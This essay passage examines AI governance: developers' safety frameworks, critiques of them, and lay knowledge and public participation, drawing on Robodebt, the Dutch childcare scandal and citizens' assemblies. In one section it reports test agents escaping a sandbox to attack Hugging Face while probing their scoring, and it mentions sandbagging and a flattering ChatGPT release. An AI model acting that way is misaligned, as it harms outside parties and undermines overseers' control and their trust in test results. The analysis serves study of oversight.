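In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev examine the ideas about the future behind such arguments. They use Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of a desirable future that institutions act on. They compared a text on extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a manifesto for faster technological progress by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on harms to marginalised communities. They argue that all three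 camps treat AI's course as more or less fixed, which narrows the range of policies governments consider.

The evidence for this is thin. It consists of one text chosen to represent each camp and doesn't include a developer's framework. Two of the texts also fit the conclusion badly, because the first calls for governments to halt or strictly control AI, and DAIR insists that people can refuse to build harmful systems. Still, DAIR's idea of refusal is a useful comparison with developers' frameworks. A developer that follows its framework learns when to add a filter or delay a release, but very little in the framework would lead it to decide that a product was not worth building.

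*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is the critique most likely to be useful to an engineer. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model sorts things.) Kroll, Smart and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, apply the study of industrial disasters to AI. They mainly argue that people can die even when every part of a system works as its designers intended. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem for the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well on a military tanker. But it behaved differently on the new aircraft, pilots did not know about the differences, and the result was a series of fatal crashes.

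Their AI example is a program that American health organisations used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers measured how ill each patient was by the cost of their past treatment. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had worried about bias but missed this form of it. The program was not a frontier model, and a bigger one with the same fault would not reach any of the thresholds in the table.

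Kroll and colleagues think developers test only their models and should also examine the hospital, the staff and the incentives. This is good advice, but a developer with millions of customers cannot inspect every hospital, so the hospital and its regulator have to do some of the work.

### The developers' replies

Developers say their frameworks were never meant to cover everything. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society address other concerns, and Google refers to its wider responsibility practices. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with the problem through other policies.

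A short framework has some advantages. A safety team that had to report on forty harms might do a poor job on the two that could kill a million people. Developers also know more about blocking requests for help making a weapon than about reducing unemployment, which is properly the work of governments.

But the other policies are weaker in that a threshold can delay a release, while a usage policy mostly restricts what customers do afterwards. If a man uses a chatbot to stalk his former wife, the company can close his account. But an employer who replaces forty clerks with a model has broken no rule, and developers want him as a customer, as they do the lonely widower. Usage policies deal with misuse, but job losses and emotional dependence can come from people using the product as its makers intended.

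Developers also reply that a threshold needs something to measure. Without a measurement, a company could call any model safe, and a critic could call the same model dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that a manipulation campaign aimed at an election involves many accounts and messages, so the company is more likely to catch it by monitoring how people use a model than by testing the model beforehand.

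The argument from measurement would be more persuasive if developers applied it evenly. OpenAI had been measuring persuasion when it stopped tracking it. One of its existing thresholds depends on whether a model is as useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", which is not a precise quantity. Anthropic (2026) said in February that to rule out that a model had crossed a similar threshold, it had to make assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded reasonably, by writing longer reports on the danger. Developers evidently accept rough measures when a harm worries them enough.

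Developers could also roughly measure some of the omitted harms. A chatbot company knows how long people talk to its product, and could ask its heaviest users whether they have withdrawn from friends. If more than a certain share had, the company could change the product before releasing the next version. This would not work for unemployment, because a developer can't see who lost a job after its customer bought a subscription.

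Lawmakers have already widened the developers' framing a little. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework to show how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. The framework covers manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It also applies to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's own definition. But OpenAI has yet to set risk levels for manipulation, which it still calls exploratory. And because the threshold applies to a single incident, a product that harmed more than 50 people in separate incidents might not meet it.

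### When AI agents under test reached real systems

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking a computer security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026), by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test scored them. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models after OpenAI disclosed this one, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

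These incidents support the developers' long-standing concern about losing control of AI. In April 2025, OpenAI warned that a model good at cyberattacks and able to work independently for long periods might get past the company's barriers and monitoring, and that OpenAI might then be unable to track any other danger. A milder version of this happened fifteen months later.

The critics had been too dismissive. Khlaaf and Myers West described autonomy as something people speculatively ascribed to models, and Kroll and colleagues rejected questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. A regulator who had followed these critics and ignored loss of control would have been badly prepared for the summer of 2026, although the break-ins do not show that AI will exterminate anyone.

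The incidents also support the critics, because OpenAI had relied too heavily on its sandbox, a computing environment for risky tests that is supposed to be cut off from the outside world. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that the attack made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had not been strong enough. Like the scientists who applied findings from clay soil to the Cumbrian peat, the company had trusted its barriers in conditions where they did not hold, in this case because the models had improved.

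The threat models also put too much of the danger after release. Google, for example, requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Its separate rules for AI that might act against its operators do cover some internal uses. But at OpenAI, the danger came from testing for a dangerous ability. Kroll and colleagues' approach is helpful here because they would examine the model, the sandbox, the scoring system and the staff's deadlines together.

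OpenAI corrected its mistake faster than the Ministry of Agriculture did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone. The company now trains its most capable models without a live internet connection and monitors all internal uses in which models have tools. In September, it halted the training and testing of its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The same report describes a new system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

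OpenAI checks its new barriers partly by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, which is sensible because the models may find gaps that people miss. But OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, as a danger that needs more research. A model that found a gap and did not report it would make the barriers look stronger than they were.

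Public deliberation probably would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A citizens' jury might have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed, but it would have needed security specialists to find the weakness. Hugging Face's staff, if anyone, were in the position of the Cumbrian farmers. They were the first to disclose the break-in, and they knew from daily work how their systems behaved under attack.

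### Where the comparison with containment breaks down

The rules for recombinant DNA are still a good model for some of this work. Google recommends increasing levels of security for more dangerous models, much as the NIH specified laboratory containment levels from P1 to P4. Google's main concern is that someone could steal a model's weights and remove the safeguards. A stolen copy would be about as hard to recall as an escaped bacterium, so strong barriers make sense in both cases.

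OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own employees, and release to the public. Containment suits research well and internal use fairly well, but at public release the company deliberately lets the model out. The NIH guidelines of 1976 prohibited the deliberate release of modified organisms, whereas an AI developer's business depends on releasing its models.

Biologists could also weaken their bacteria without making them much less useful, since a strain that dies outside the laboratory can still copy a gene. AI is harder to weaken in this way because the dangerous ability may be the one customers want. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, although it rated the model Critical, its highest level of danger. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had helped find 588 previously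 unknown weaknesses in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Finding such weaknesses is useful both to the people who maintain Linux and to criminals.

Restricting the model to vetted customers is a reasonable compromise, similar to allowing only trained staff into a P4 laboratory. But the customers work outside OpenAI, so the model's safety depends partly on how carefully dozens of other organisations choose their employees and protect their passwords.

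Developers are also changing their rules while their products are on sale. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions in two years, and in August OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. Developers should revise rules that no longer fit the technology, as the NIH did. But the biologists paused before they wrote their rules, then relaxed them as evidence came in. AI developers have paused some of their work but have kept selling their existing models while deciding on the rules.

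Once a model is on sale, containment does not protect against harms from ordinary use. A clerk can lose her job, or a widower can stop seeing his friends, even if every barrier holds. Medicines are a closer comparison at this stage. Regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after doctors start prescribing a drug, including from patients who took it as directed. AI developers also monitor their products after release, but mainly to find people who misuse them.

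## What do people affected by AI know that experts do not?

People harmed by ordinary use of AI may be the first to notice the harm. STS scholars would expect this based on the 1986 case of the Cumbrian sheep farmers, but that case does not show that people affected by AI have comparable knowledge.

An AI case is a real parallel only if the affected people knew something specific, officials or companies ignored it, and events confirmed it. The kind of knowledge also matters, because someone can be right about one kind of thing and wrong about others. A benefit claimant may know a fact, such as which weeks she worked. She may understand the circumstances, for instance that people who sleep on friends' sofas often don't get their post. Or she may judge correctly that an institution is being dishonest with her.

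The two best-documented candidate cases are government schemes in Australia and the Netherlands. Both involved automated decisions about people who relied on benefits, but neither used anything like a modern chatbot, and the Australian program's calculations were mostly division. The cases are useful as evidence because official inquiries questioned ministers and civil servants about them under oath.

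### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a computer program to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's income. The program took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and treated any mismatch with their reported earnings as a possible debt.

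A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job, claim benefits, and truthfully report no income. The program would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden that amount each time she claimed. Unless she could produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier, she could get a bill.

The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people through its Robodebt scheme, according to The New Daily (2023). BBC's *Robodebt* says the scheme affected more than half a million people. The larger figure probably includes people who received a demand but never paid.

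The student's knowledge was factual. She knew when she had worked, which a yearly total could not show. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government persisted with the scheme until November 2019, despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, though an appeal would have taken the question to a more public hearing. The Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging unlawful in late 2019, and in 2020 the government reduced all such debts to zero.

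The Conversation concluded that victims and their advocates had been "right all along". They were right about the method, because averaging could not identify claimants who had misreported their income, though some may have done so.

Advocates and frontline staff also knew the setting in which Robodebt operated. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials consult advocacy groups before changing the benefits system, and hold "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff". It wanted senior managers to spend time serving the public, and policies to allow for people who move often or cannot use a computer. It also wanted the government to let independent experts examine its algorithms, so it did not treat the knowledge of advocates and staff as a substitute for expertise.

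Claimants who suspected dishonesty were also right. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on the "dishonesty and collusion" that concealed the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

This last finding makes Robodebt less like Cumbria than it first appears. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law, and anyone who had worked irregular shifts could see the problem with the arithmetic. The scientists in Cumbria sincerely believed a mistaken model and lacked knowledge the farmers could have given them. The Australian officials had much of the relevant knowledge and ignored it, so the case illustrates a problem of power more than the limits of expertise.

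### The Dutch childcare allowance

The Dutch government pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and the parents pay the rest. For years, the tax authority could demand the whole year's allowance back if it found a mistake, such as a missing signature or a shortfall in the parents' share. A mother who had received €10,000 and paid her childminder €100 too little could owe the full €10,000, even though the childminder already had the money. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, notes that the poorest parents generally faced the largest demands because they had received the largest allowances.

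The law did not require officials to be this strict. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised that they could reduce an allowance in proportion to the mistake. Officials chose the stricter reading, and the highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019.

A self-learning model picked out suspicious applications for officials to check by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way from at least March 2016 to October 2018. But automation was only part of the affair. Most of the harm documented by the parliamentary inquiry, which had no mandate to examine the model, came from the repayment rule and officials' suspicion of parents.

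The parents knew whether they had used the childcare and what mistake they had made. Officials nevertheless stopped payments to whole groups at once, assuming that about 80% of the people in them had done something wrong. The inquiry found no figures to support that assumption. In a case known as CAF 11, officials carried on even after investigators found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation.

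Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority deemed 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence, which barred them from a repayment plan they could afford. A later random check found the label unjustified in 94% of cases, including those in which officials had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parents what it was. Some of these parents may still have made mistakes, but officials rarely had documented grounds for disbelieving them.

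Parents also knew what these repayment demands did to a household. In December 2013 and June 2014, Lodewijk Asscher, the minister for social affairs, received several letters from victims and on their behalf. His officials had already told him that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents misled by advertisements for "free childcare". In 2017 a senior specialist at the tax authority and then the national ombudsman recommended compensation for the CAF 11 parents. For years, ministers treated such warnings as being about isolated cases.

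This case resembles Cumbria more than Robodebt does, because many officials seem to have believed they were catching fraudsters. It also shows the limits of what affected people know. A father could know that the tax authority had wronged him, but not that it had done the same to tens of thousands of others, or that a computer model was using his nationality. The ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament had to put the individual cases together, and the data protection authority had to examine the model.

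The parents had good reason to doubt the government's honesty. The inquiry found that parliament had repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information. The government resigned in January 2021, after promising each family at least €30,000, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). Three years later, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) described a couple, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, who were still fighting to get their children back from foster care.

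### Content moderators

Content moderators decide whether to remove violent or abusive posts, and their decisions help train software that does the same job. In 2018 an American moderator, Selena Scola, sued Facebook, saying the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay US$52 million to more than 10,000 current and former moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. In Kenya, a hospital psychiatrist later diagnosed the disorder in more than 140 moderators who had worked for a Facebook contractor.

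Content moderators know what the job did to them, but the evidence of harm is weaker than an inquiry's findings, because the Kenyan moderators had volunteered for assessment as part of a lawsuit and nobody compared them with similar people in other jobs. Facebook could also have learned that the material was dangerous to watch without hearing it from moderators, since psychologists had long studied police officers who view images of abuse.

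Their knowledge of the setting is more distinctive. Under the American settlement, moderators were to get tools that muted videos and showed them in black and white by default. A moderator who watches hundreds of clips in a shift can say whether those tools help. She may also know that a word that looks harmless in translation is a threat in her town. A company's engineers could easily miss the threat if none of them spoke the language.

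### Chatbot users and their families

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. After he died, they had read his long conversations with ChatGPT.

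These families had evidence of how a chatbot behaves with one unhappy teenager over weeks or months, which a tester who asks it a few alarming questions would not see. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked most reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits.

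Events have therefore supported what the families said about long conversations. But a settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death, and the first families found out what was happening too late to warn anyone. The case is a better parallel for parents who complained after Garcia's lawsuit had made the danger public.

Users can fail to notice this kind of harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people and agreed with their bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that users in small trials had seemed to like it, while some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' response. Other users then posted examples of the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

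The farmers could usually see when a sheep was losing condition, but a man who enjoys a chatbot's praise may be the last to notice that it has made him vain or isolated. His sister may see it sooner. The people affected can also want opposite things. When OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT that August, so many users protested that the company quickly restored it for paying customers. Those users knew what the model meant to them, but their attachment does not show that it was good for them.

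### From sheep farmers to AI policy

Some recent writers have applied the Cumbrian case to AI. In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, Waldman (2026) draws three lessons from it for technology policy. Expert advice changes as it passes through institutions, for example when an adviser leaves out her doubts because a minister wants a definite answer. No single field covers everything that matters about a technology, so a degree in computer science should not give someone priority in making AI policy. Because people and weather are hard to predict, governments should err on the side of precaution.

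In the published essay, Waldman drops the earlier claim that the farmers predicted years of contamination and says, more plausibly, that they warned the scientists about the fells' unusual soil and the behaviour of grazing sheep. But the essay contains no AI case in which affected people knew something that experts missed. Waldman suggests consulting experts on AI's harms, such as labour organisers, critical scholars and outside auditors, and most of them are professionals. Waldman adds that lay expertise "should also be included", without saying how.

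Precaution would not always have helped the farmers either, because a stricter ban would have cost them more. They needed an honest warning that the ban might last for years, so that they could plan.

Illingworth (2026) argues in *Slow AI* that when people distrust AI, the usual response is to announce an "AI literacy gap" and explain how the technology works. He sees this as another case of the deficit model, because it treats a question about trust as a lack of information. For example, if a nurse distrusts her hospital's new software because the supplier hid its error rate, teaching her about neural networks would not address her reason for distrusting it.

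But the deficit model is partly right, as Illingworth's own evidence suggests. In a game he built, players try to tell real academic references from ones an AI made up, and most score at around chance. He also reports that more than a hundred invented references got past the reviewers of 51 papers at a leading AI conference in 2025. The players and reviewers do lack something, and teaching them to look up every reference would help. The nurse is different because her distrust is a judgement about the supplier. Illingworth accepts that local knowledge is not always right, a point some retellings of the Cumbrian case omit.

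### What "reliable" means in an orchard

In *Curated information frameworks and the Governance of artificial intelligence* (LaRosa, 2026), Emily LaRosa of the University of Bergen proposes a way to bring local knowledge into the governance of AI. A curated information framework is a document that sets out what each group needs to know about an AI system, when, in what form, and from whom. The people concerned help write it and revise it as the system changes.

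In 2024 LaRosa tried this with a robot that researchers at Oregon State University were developing to pick apples. She interviewed engineers, growers, representatives of farmworkers and others, then surveyed the participants and brought them together for a workshop. They discussed a situation in which the robot leaves more than half the ripe apples on a tree and moves on without giving a reason, while a human picker follows to collect what it missed.

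LaRosa found that people meant different things by "reliable". An engineer meant that the robot performed within its technical tolerances. A grower asked about the return on his investment, and farmworkers commonly asked, "Will it hurt me?" A robot could satisfy the engineer and the grower and still swing its arm in a way the person behind it could not anticipate.

The participants next worked out what information each group needed and whether sharing it could do harm. They decided, for example, that farmworkers needed safety explanations tied to movements they could see, while growers needed summaries of costs and operations. Everyone could edit the draft for two weeks before publication. LaRosa recommends updating such a document every three months and bringing people together again each year, but the project's timetable limited how much of this she could do.

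The farmworkers' question supplied a useful test that the robot ought to pass, but engineers would have to find out whether it did. In Cumbria, the farmers also supplied facts about grass and prices. LaRosa's case therefore supports letting workers help define success, but it is weaker evidence that they know facts engineers don't.

LaRosa interpreted the interviews herself and does not say how many people gave each answer. She reports that participants became more confident about interpreting the robot's behaviour, but she does not give the survey results or report that anyone redesigned the robot. She acknowledges a larger limit, that a framework does not by itself give anyone power. A grower could read that workers fear the robot's arm and buy the robot anyway. LaRosa thinks frameworks need to be part of purchasing decisions and regulatory reviews, where someone could make a sale depend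 on them.

### Harms that nobody has lived through

The strongest objection to relying on affected people's knowledge is that some AI harms have not happened yet. The farmers could draw on a lifetime of keeping sheep, and the Australian student had her payslips, but nobody has lived through an epidemic engineered with an AI model's help or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Survivors of such events might have a great deal to contribute, but governments have to act before the events happen.

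Waldman's other historical case illustrates the problem. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was about twice as powerful as its designers had predicted, and radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, outside the official danger zone. The 23 men on board knew the sea well but could not tell from experience what the ash was. They spent six hours hauling in their gear while the ash settled on them, and one man licked it. American doctors later said the crew would recover within about a month. Japanese doctors doubted this, and in September the first of the fishermen died.

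Waldman presents the *Lucky Dragon* as a companion case to Cumbria, but it fits the objection better. Only other experts could correct the American experts about radiation sickness. The fishermen did have some useful knowledge of the setting, though. Any of them could have told the planners that a boat might miss a warning published after it had left port.

Even an unprecedented disaster would happen in places that some people know well. A care-home manager with no special insight into engineered viruses may know that her night staff also work at another home across town, so an infection in one would soon reach the other. A hospital technician knows which machines still run on software too old to update. Such knowledge helps a government limit the damage from an epidemic or a cyberattack, but it does not help anyone estimate how likely such an event is.

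Experts have not lived through these disasters either, as defenders of lay knowledge can point out, but they can run experiments, and most people have no comparable way to learn. A biologist, for example, can check whether a model corrects a beginner's laboratory mistakes. Security specialists learned something about loss of control when AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody has experienced the extreme version.

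A better reply is that people can judge the institutions in charge. The Dutch parents could not inspect the tax authority's computer model, but they could tell that officials were not listening to them. Someone who knows no virology can notice when an AI company drops a promise or reveals an accident only after the victim has. Such judgments are a good reason to demand outside checks, but they don't reliably show how large the danger is, because a company's honesty doesn't determine whether it is right about its model.

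People can also say which losses they would accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a new model would raise the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000 but bring forward a cancer drug by two years. A woman with that cancer and a healthy farmer in another country could both understand these facts and still disagree. She might want the model released, while the farmer, who would share the risk and perhaps never see the drug, might not.

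People often respond badly to large or unfamiliar numbers. In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups of Americans what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people barely distinguish between 2,000 birds and 200,000, their first reaction to a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic may not reveal much about what they would accept. A government would learn more by comparing the risk with one people already live with, such as the chance of dying on the road, and giving them time to think.

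## Does public participation change decisions about AI?

Since 2023, AI companies, a county council, a university and a research institute have asked members of the public what they want from AI. STS scholars would judge these exercises by whether participants could change the question and whether anyone had to respond to their answer. The GM Nation debate of 2003 did badly on the second test, because ministers never made clear what they would do with the result.

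### What two developers did with public input

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules its models should follow, within the limits of the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winner collected difficult cases, as judges do, instead of writing general rules. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not bind it. In August 2025 it published a follow-up in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its own rules, changed some rules and declined to change others.

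In October 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, published the results of asking about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants resembled the population in age, sex, income and region. About half of what they agreed on matched Anthropic's existing constitution, the list of principles it used in training. Anthropic trained a small model on each list and found that the model trained on the public's list was about as capable as the other and somewhat less biased.

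However, the method kept only rules with wide support. Participants were divided over whether a chatbot should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the public's constitution included no rule on it. The model will still have to answer questions where the two conflict, and its developers will have decided how it answers them.

The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. Rose, who worked on policy at Meta and now works at IBM, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that people saw many of these early efforts as "nice to have" and easily kept them away from the main decisions.

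Both companies asked how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to build the next one or how much risk other people should bear while the companies tested it.

### A county asks its residents

The council of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold a civic assembly on how the county government should use AI, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). The organisers wrote to thousands of residents and chose members at random from those who replied, so that the group would resemble the county. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the number who began work in May 2026 as 40, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives 29. If both figures are right, about a quarter of the members left early, and those who stayed may have been unusually keen.

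The members met for three weekends. They heard from law professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, and acted out scenes such as a 911 call to an AI operator that could not recognize that somebody was having a heart attack. They passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% support. They wanted staff to disclose when AI helped answer a resident's email, humans to make all final decisions, and a board to classify the county's AI systems by risk. A proposal to use AI to help employees rather than replace whole departments failed with 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

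An organiser had promised that members would "start with a blank page". But when some of them raised the environmental effects of data centres, facilitators steered them back to the topic, partly to focus on what the county directly controls. The members who objected wrote a list of environmental proposals in their own time, which the facilitators agreed to add as an appendix. The argument about county control looks weak in hindsight, because in June, before the assembly was due to present its report, the county council imposed an emergency pause of at least six months on data centre development, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*.

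The members also did not hear from the county staff whose work they were regulating. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although a councillor had suggested sending some from the IT department. This reversed the Cumbrian mistake, since here the lay people lacked the officials' practical knowledge. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit nearer 5%. Staff who ran the systems could have pointed out that a wrong word in a training video matters much less than a wrong prompt during an emergency call.

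HeraldNet reported that the council was expected to say which proposals it would adopt and why, which would be a fuller response than GM Nation's participants received. Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council recognised the assembly's work in July. New America announced an online discussion for that November, *Assembling in the Age of AI*, with two councillors among the speakers. The announcement mentions the assembly's 35 recommendations but no resulting rule.

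### Freer questions in Switzerland and Britain

An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 had much more freedom. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of the 734 who filled in a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days, and a weighted draw picked 40 of them. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the members identified eight groups of issues themselves, reduced them to five, and wrote 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for things made by people.

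Nobody had to respond to the assembly's proposals, which the organisers call a "working basis" for politicians and others to consider. Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, so the participants already had a stronger way to change policy than the assembly.

The organiser's interests are a bigger worry. An EPFL professor gave the introductory lecture on AI, and the assembly later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as a possible recipient. Participants also thought better of AI by the end than at the start. A technical university is an obvious place to learn about AI, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality highly, but it is hard to notice what a lecturer has left out. An assembly that had spent its first day with trade unionists might have made different recommendations.

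O'Keeffe, Kambo and colleagues worked with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton for *Making good* (2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. Publicly funded research programmes supported the study, and local "community researchers" helped design it and interpret the results. Participants defined "public good" in their own words before relating it to AI. They accepted that AI mattered to the economy, but doubted that treating social problems as opportunities to use AI would do much good. Genus and Stirling had made a similar criticism of European innovation policy.

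The study ended with four expectations, including that people should use AI considerately and only where it is necessary and effective. Like the Asilomar principles of 2017, the expectations are hard to disagree with. The participants' views on particular uses, such as facial recognition by the police, are probably more useful to an official making a decision.

| Exercise | Could participants change the question? | Did anyone have to respond? |
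|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Only within the subject of how models behave | No |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | They could add rules for the chatbot | No |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | Slightly, through an appendix | The council was expected to give reasons |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Yes | No |
| Belfast, Brixton and Southampton, 2024–25 | Largely | No |

The participants with the most control over the question were not entitled to a response, probably because of who was asking. A council asks about things it can do, so it has a reason to keep participants on that subject. A university can let them discuss anything, since it has no power to carry out proposals such as a tax on AI companies. Even bodies with power may not use what they hear. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute noted doubts about whether policy makers had the ability or the will to take the results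 of public participation seriously.

A national parliament could offer both freedom and a response, because it can act on almost anything. An Irish parliamentary committee on AI included a citizens' assembly among the 85 recommendations reported in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee asked for one again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The assembly that the Irish parliament set up in 2016 on abortion and other subjects is a good precedent. Parliament required the government to respond to each of its recommendations, and a referendum legalised abortion two years later.

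About 150 randomly selected citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations after a three-month panel that covered AI among many other subjects. The Commission promised only that these would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

### Participation without an invitation

Seattle residents got a faster result without being consulted. In April 2026 they learned that four companies wanted to build five large data centres, which would have used a third as much electricity as the whole city. The mayor and council received more than 98,000 letters, two of the companies dropped their plans, and in June the council voted 9–0 for a one-year moratorium. These figures come from Common Dreams' *We're Not a Company Town*, a sympathetic report. That many letters would be about one for every eight people in the city, so some people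 probably wrote more than once or lived elsewhere.

The letter writers chose their own question. They also had leverage, because the companies needed permission to build and the councillors needed votes. Chilvers and Kearnes, who want researchers to study protests as well as official consultations, would count this as participation. But it gives organised people with strong opinions more influence than everybody else, which random selection is supposed to correct. It also works best against things that need a local site, since Seattle can refuse a data centre but can't easily stop its residents from using a model trained in Texas.

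### Design fixes, free labour and capture

In *Participation is not a design fix for machine learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and three colleagues warned that developers could treat participation as one more way to fix a product. A company might consult patients about the wording of a medical chatbot and then claim their support without asking whether they would rather see a doctor. Sloane and her colleagues also pointed out that the public already works on AI, often unpaid and without knowing it. For example, people who click on pictures of traffic lights to prove they are human have helped label images for training.

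Formal exercises can underpay people too. Snohomish paid each member $500. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* estimates the work at around 40 hours, which makes the pay about $12.50 an hour, well below Washington's minimum wage of about $17. Jurors are paid even less, but a court has to act on their verdict.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the whole programme is misguided, partly because wider participation duplicates the work of existing institutions, takes a lot of time and money, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to call for it. The burden also falls unevenly, since a retired engineer can spare three weekends more easily than a cleaner with two jobs. Paying people and providing childcare, as Snohomish did, helps but costs more.

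Rose answers doubts about the public's competence by proposing that the public set values and priorities while experts work out how to carry them out. Collins and Evans would recognise this division. The argument over error rates in Snohomish shows that it can be hard to apply. How many mistakes to tolerate is a question of values, but nobody can answer it sensibly without knowing the consequences of those mistakes.

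Rose also claims that public input improves policy and restores trust, and cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government experimented with digital consultation. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and controlled Covid unusually well in 2020, and either could explain much of the increase.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Montréal, provides more direct evidence on feasibility. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped produce 37,710 comparisons between pictures of public spaces, which Mushkani used to adjust an image generator. In a later workshop, residents preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and had no preference in 1,100. So the public can change what a model produces, but two years is a lot of work for a change that left residents with no preference in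 just over half of the judgements. Mushkani would rather record this indifference than force it into a single score, which at least prevents a city from claiming more support than it has.

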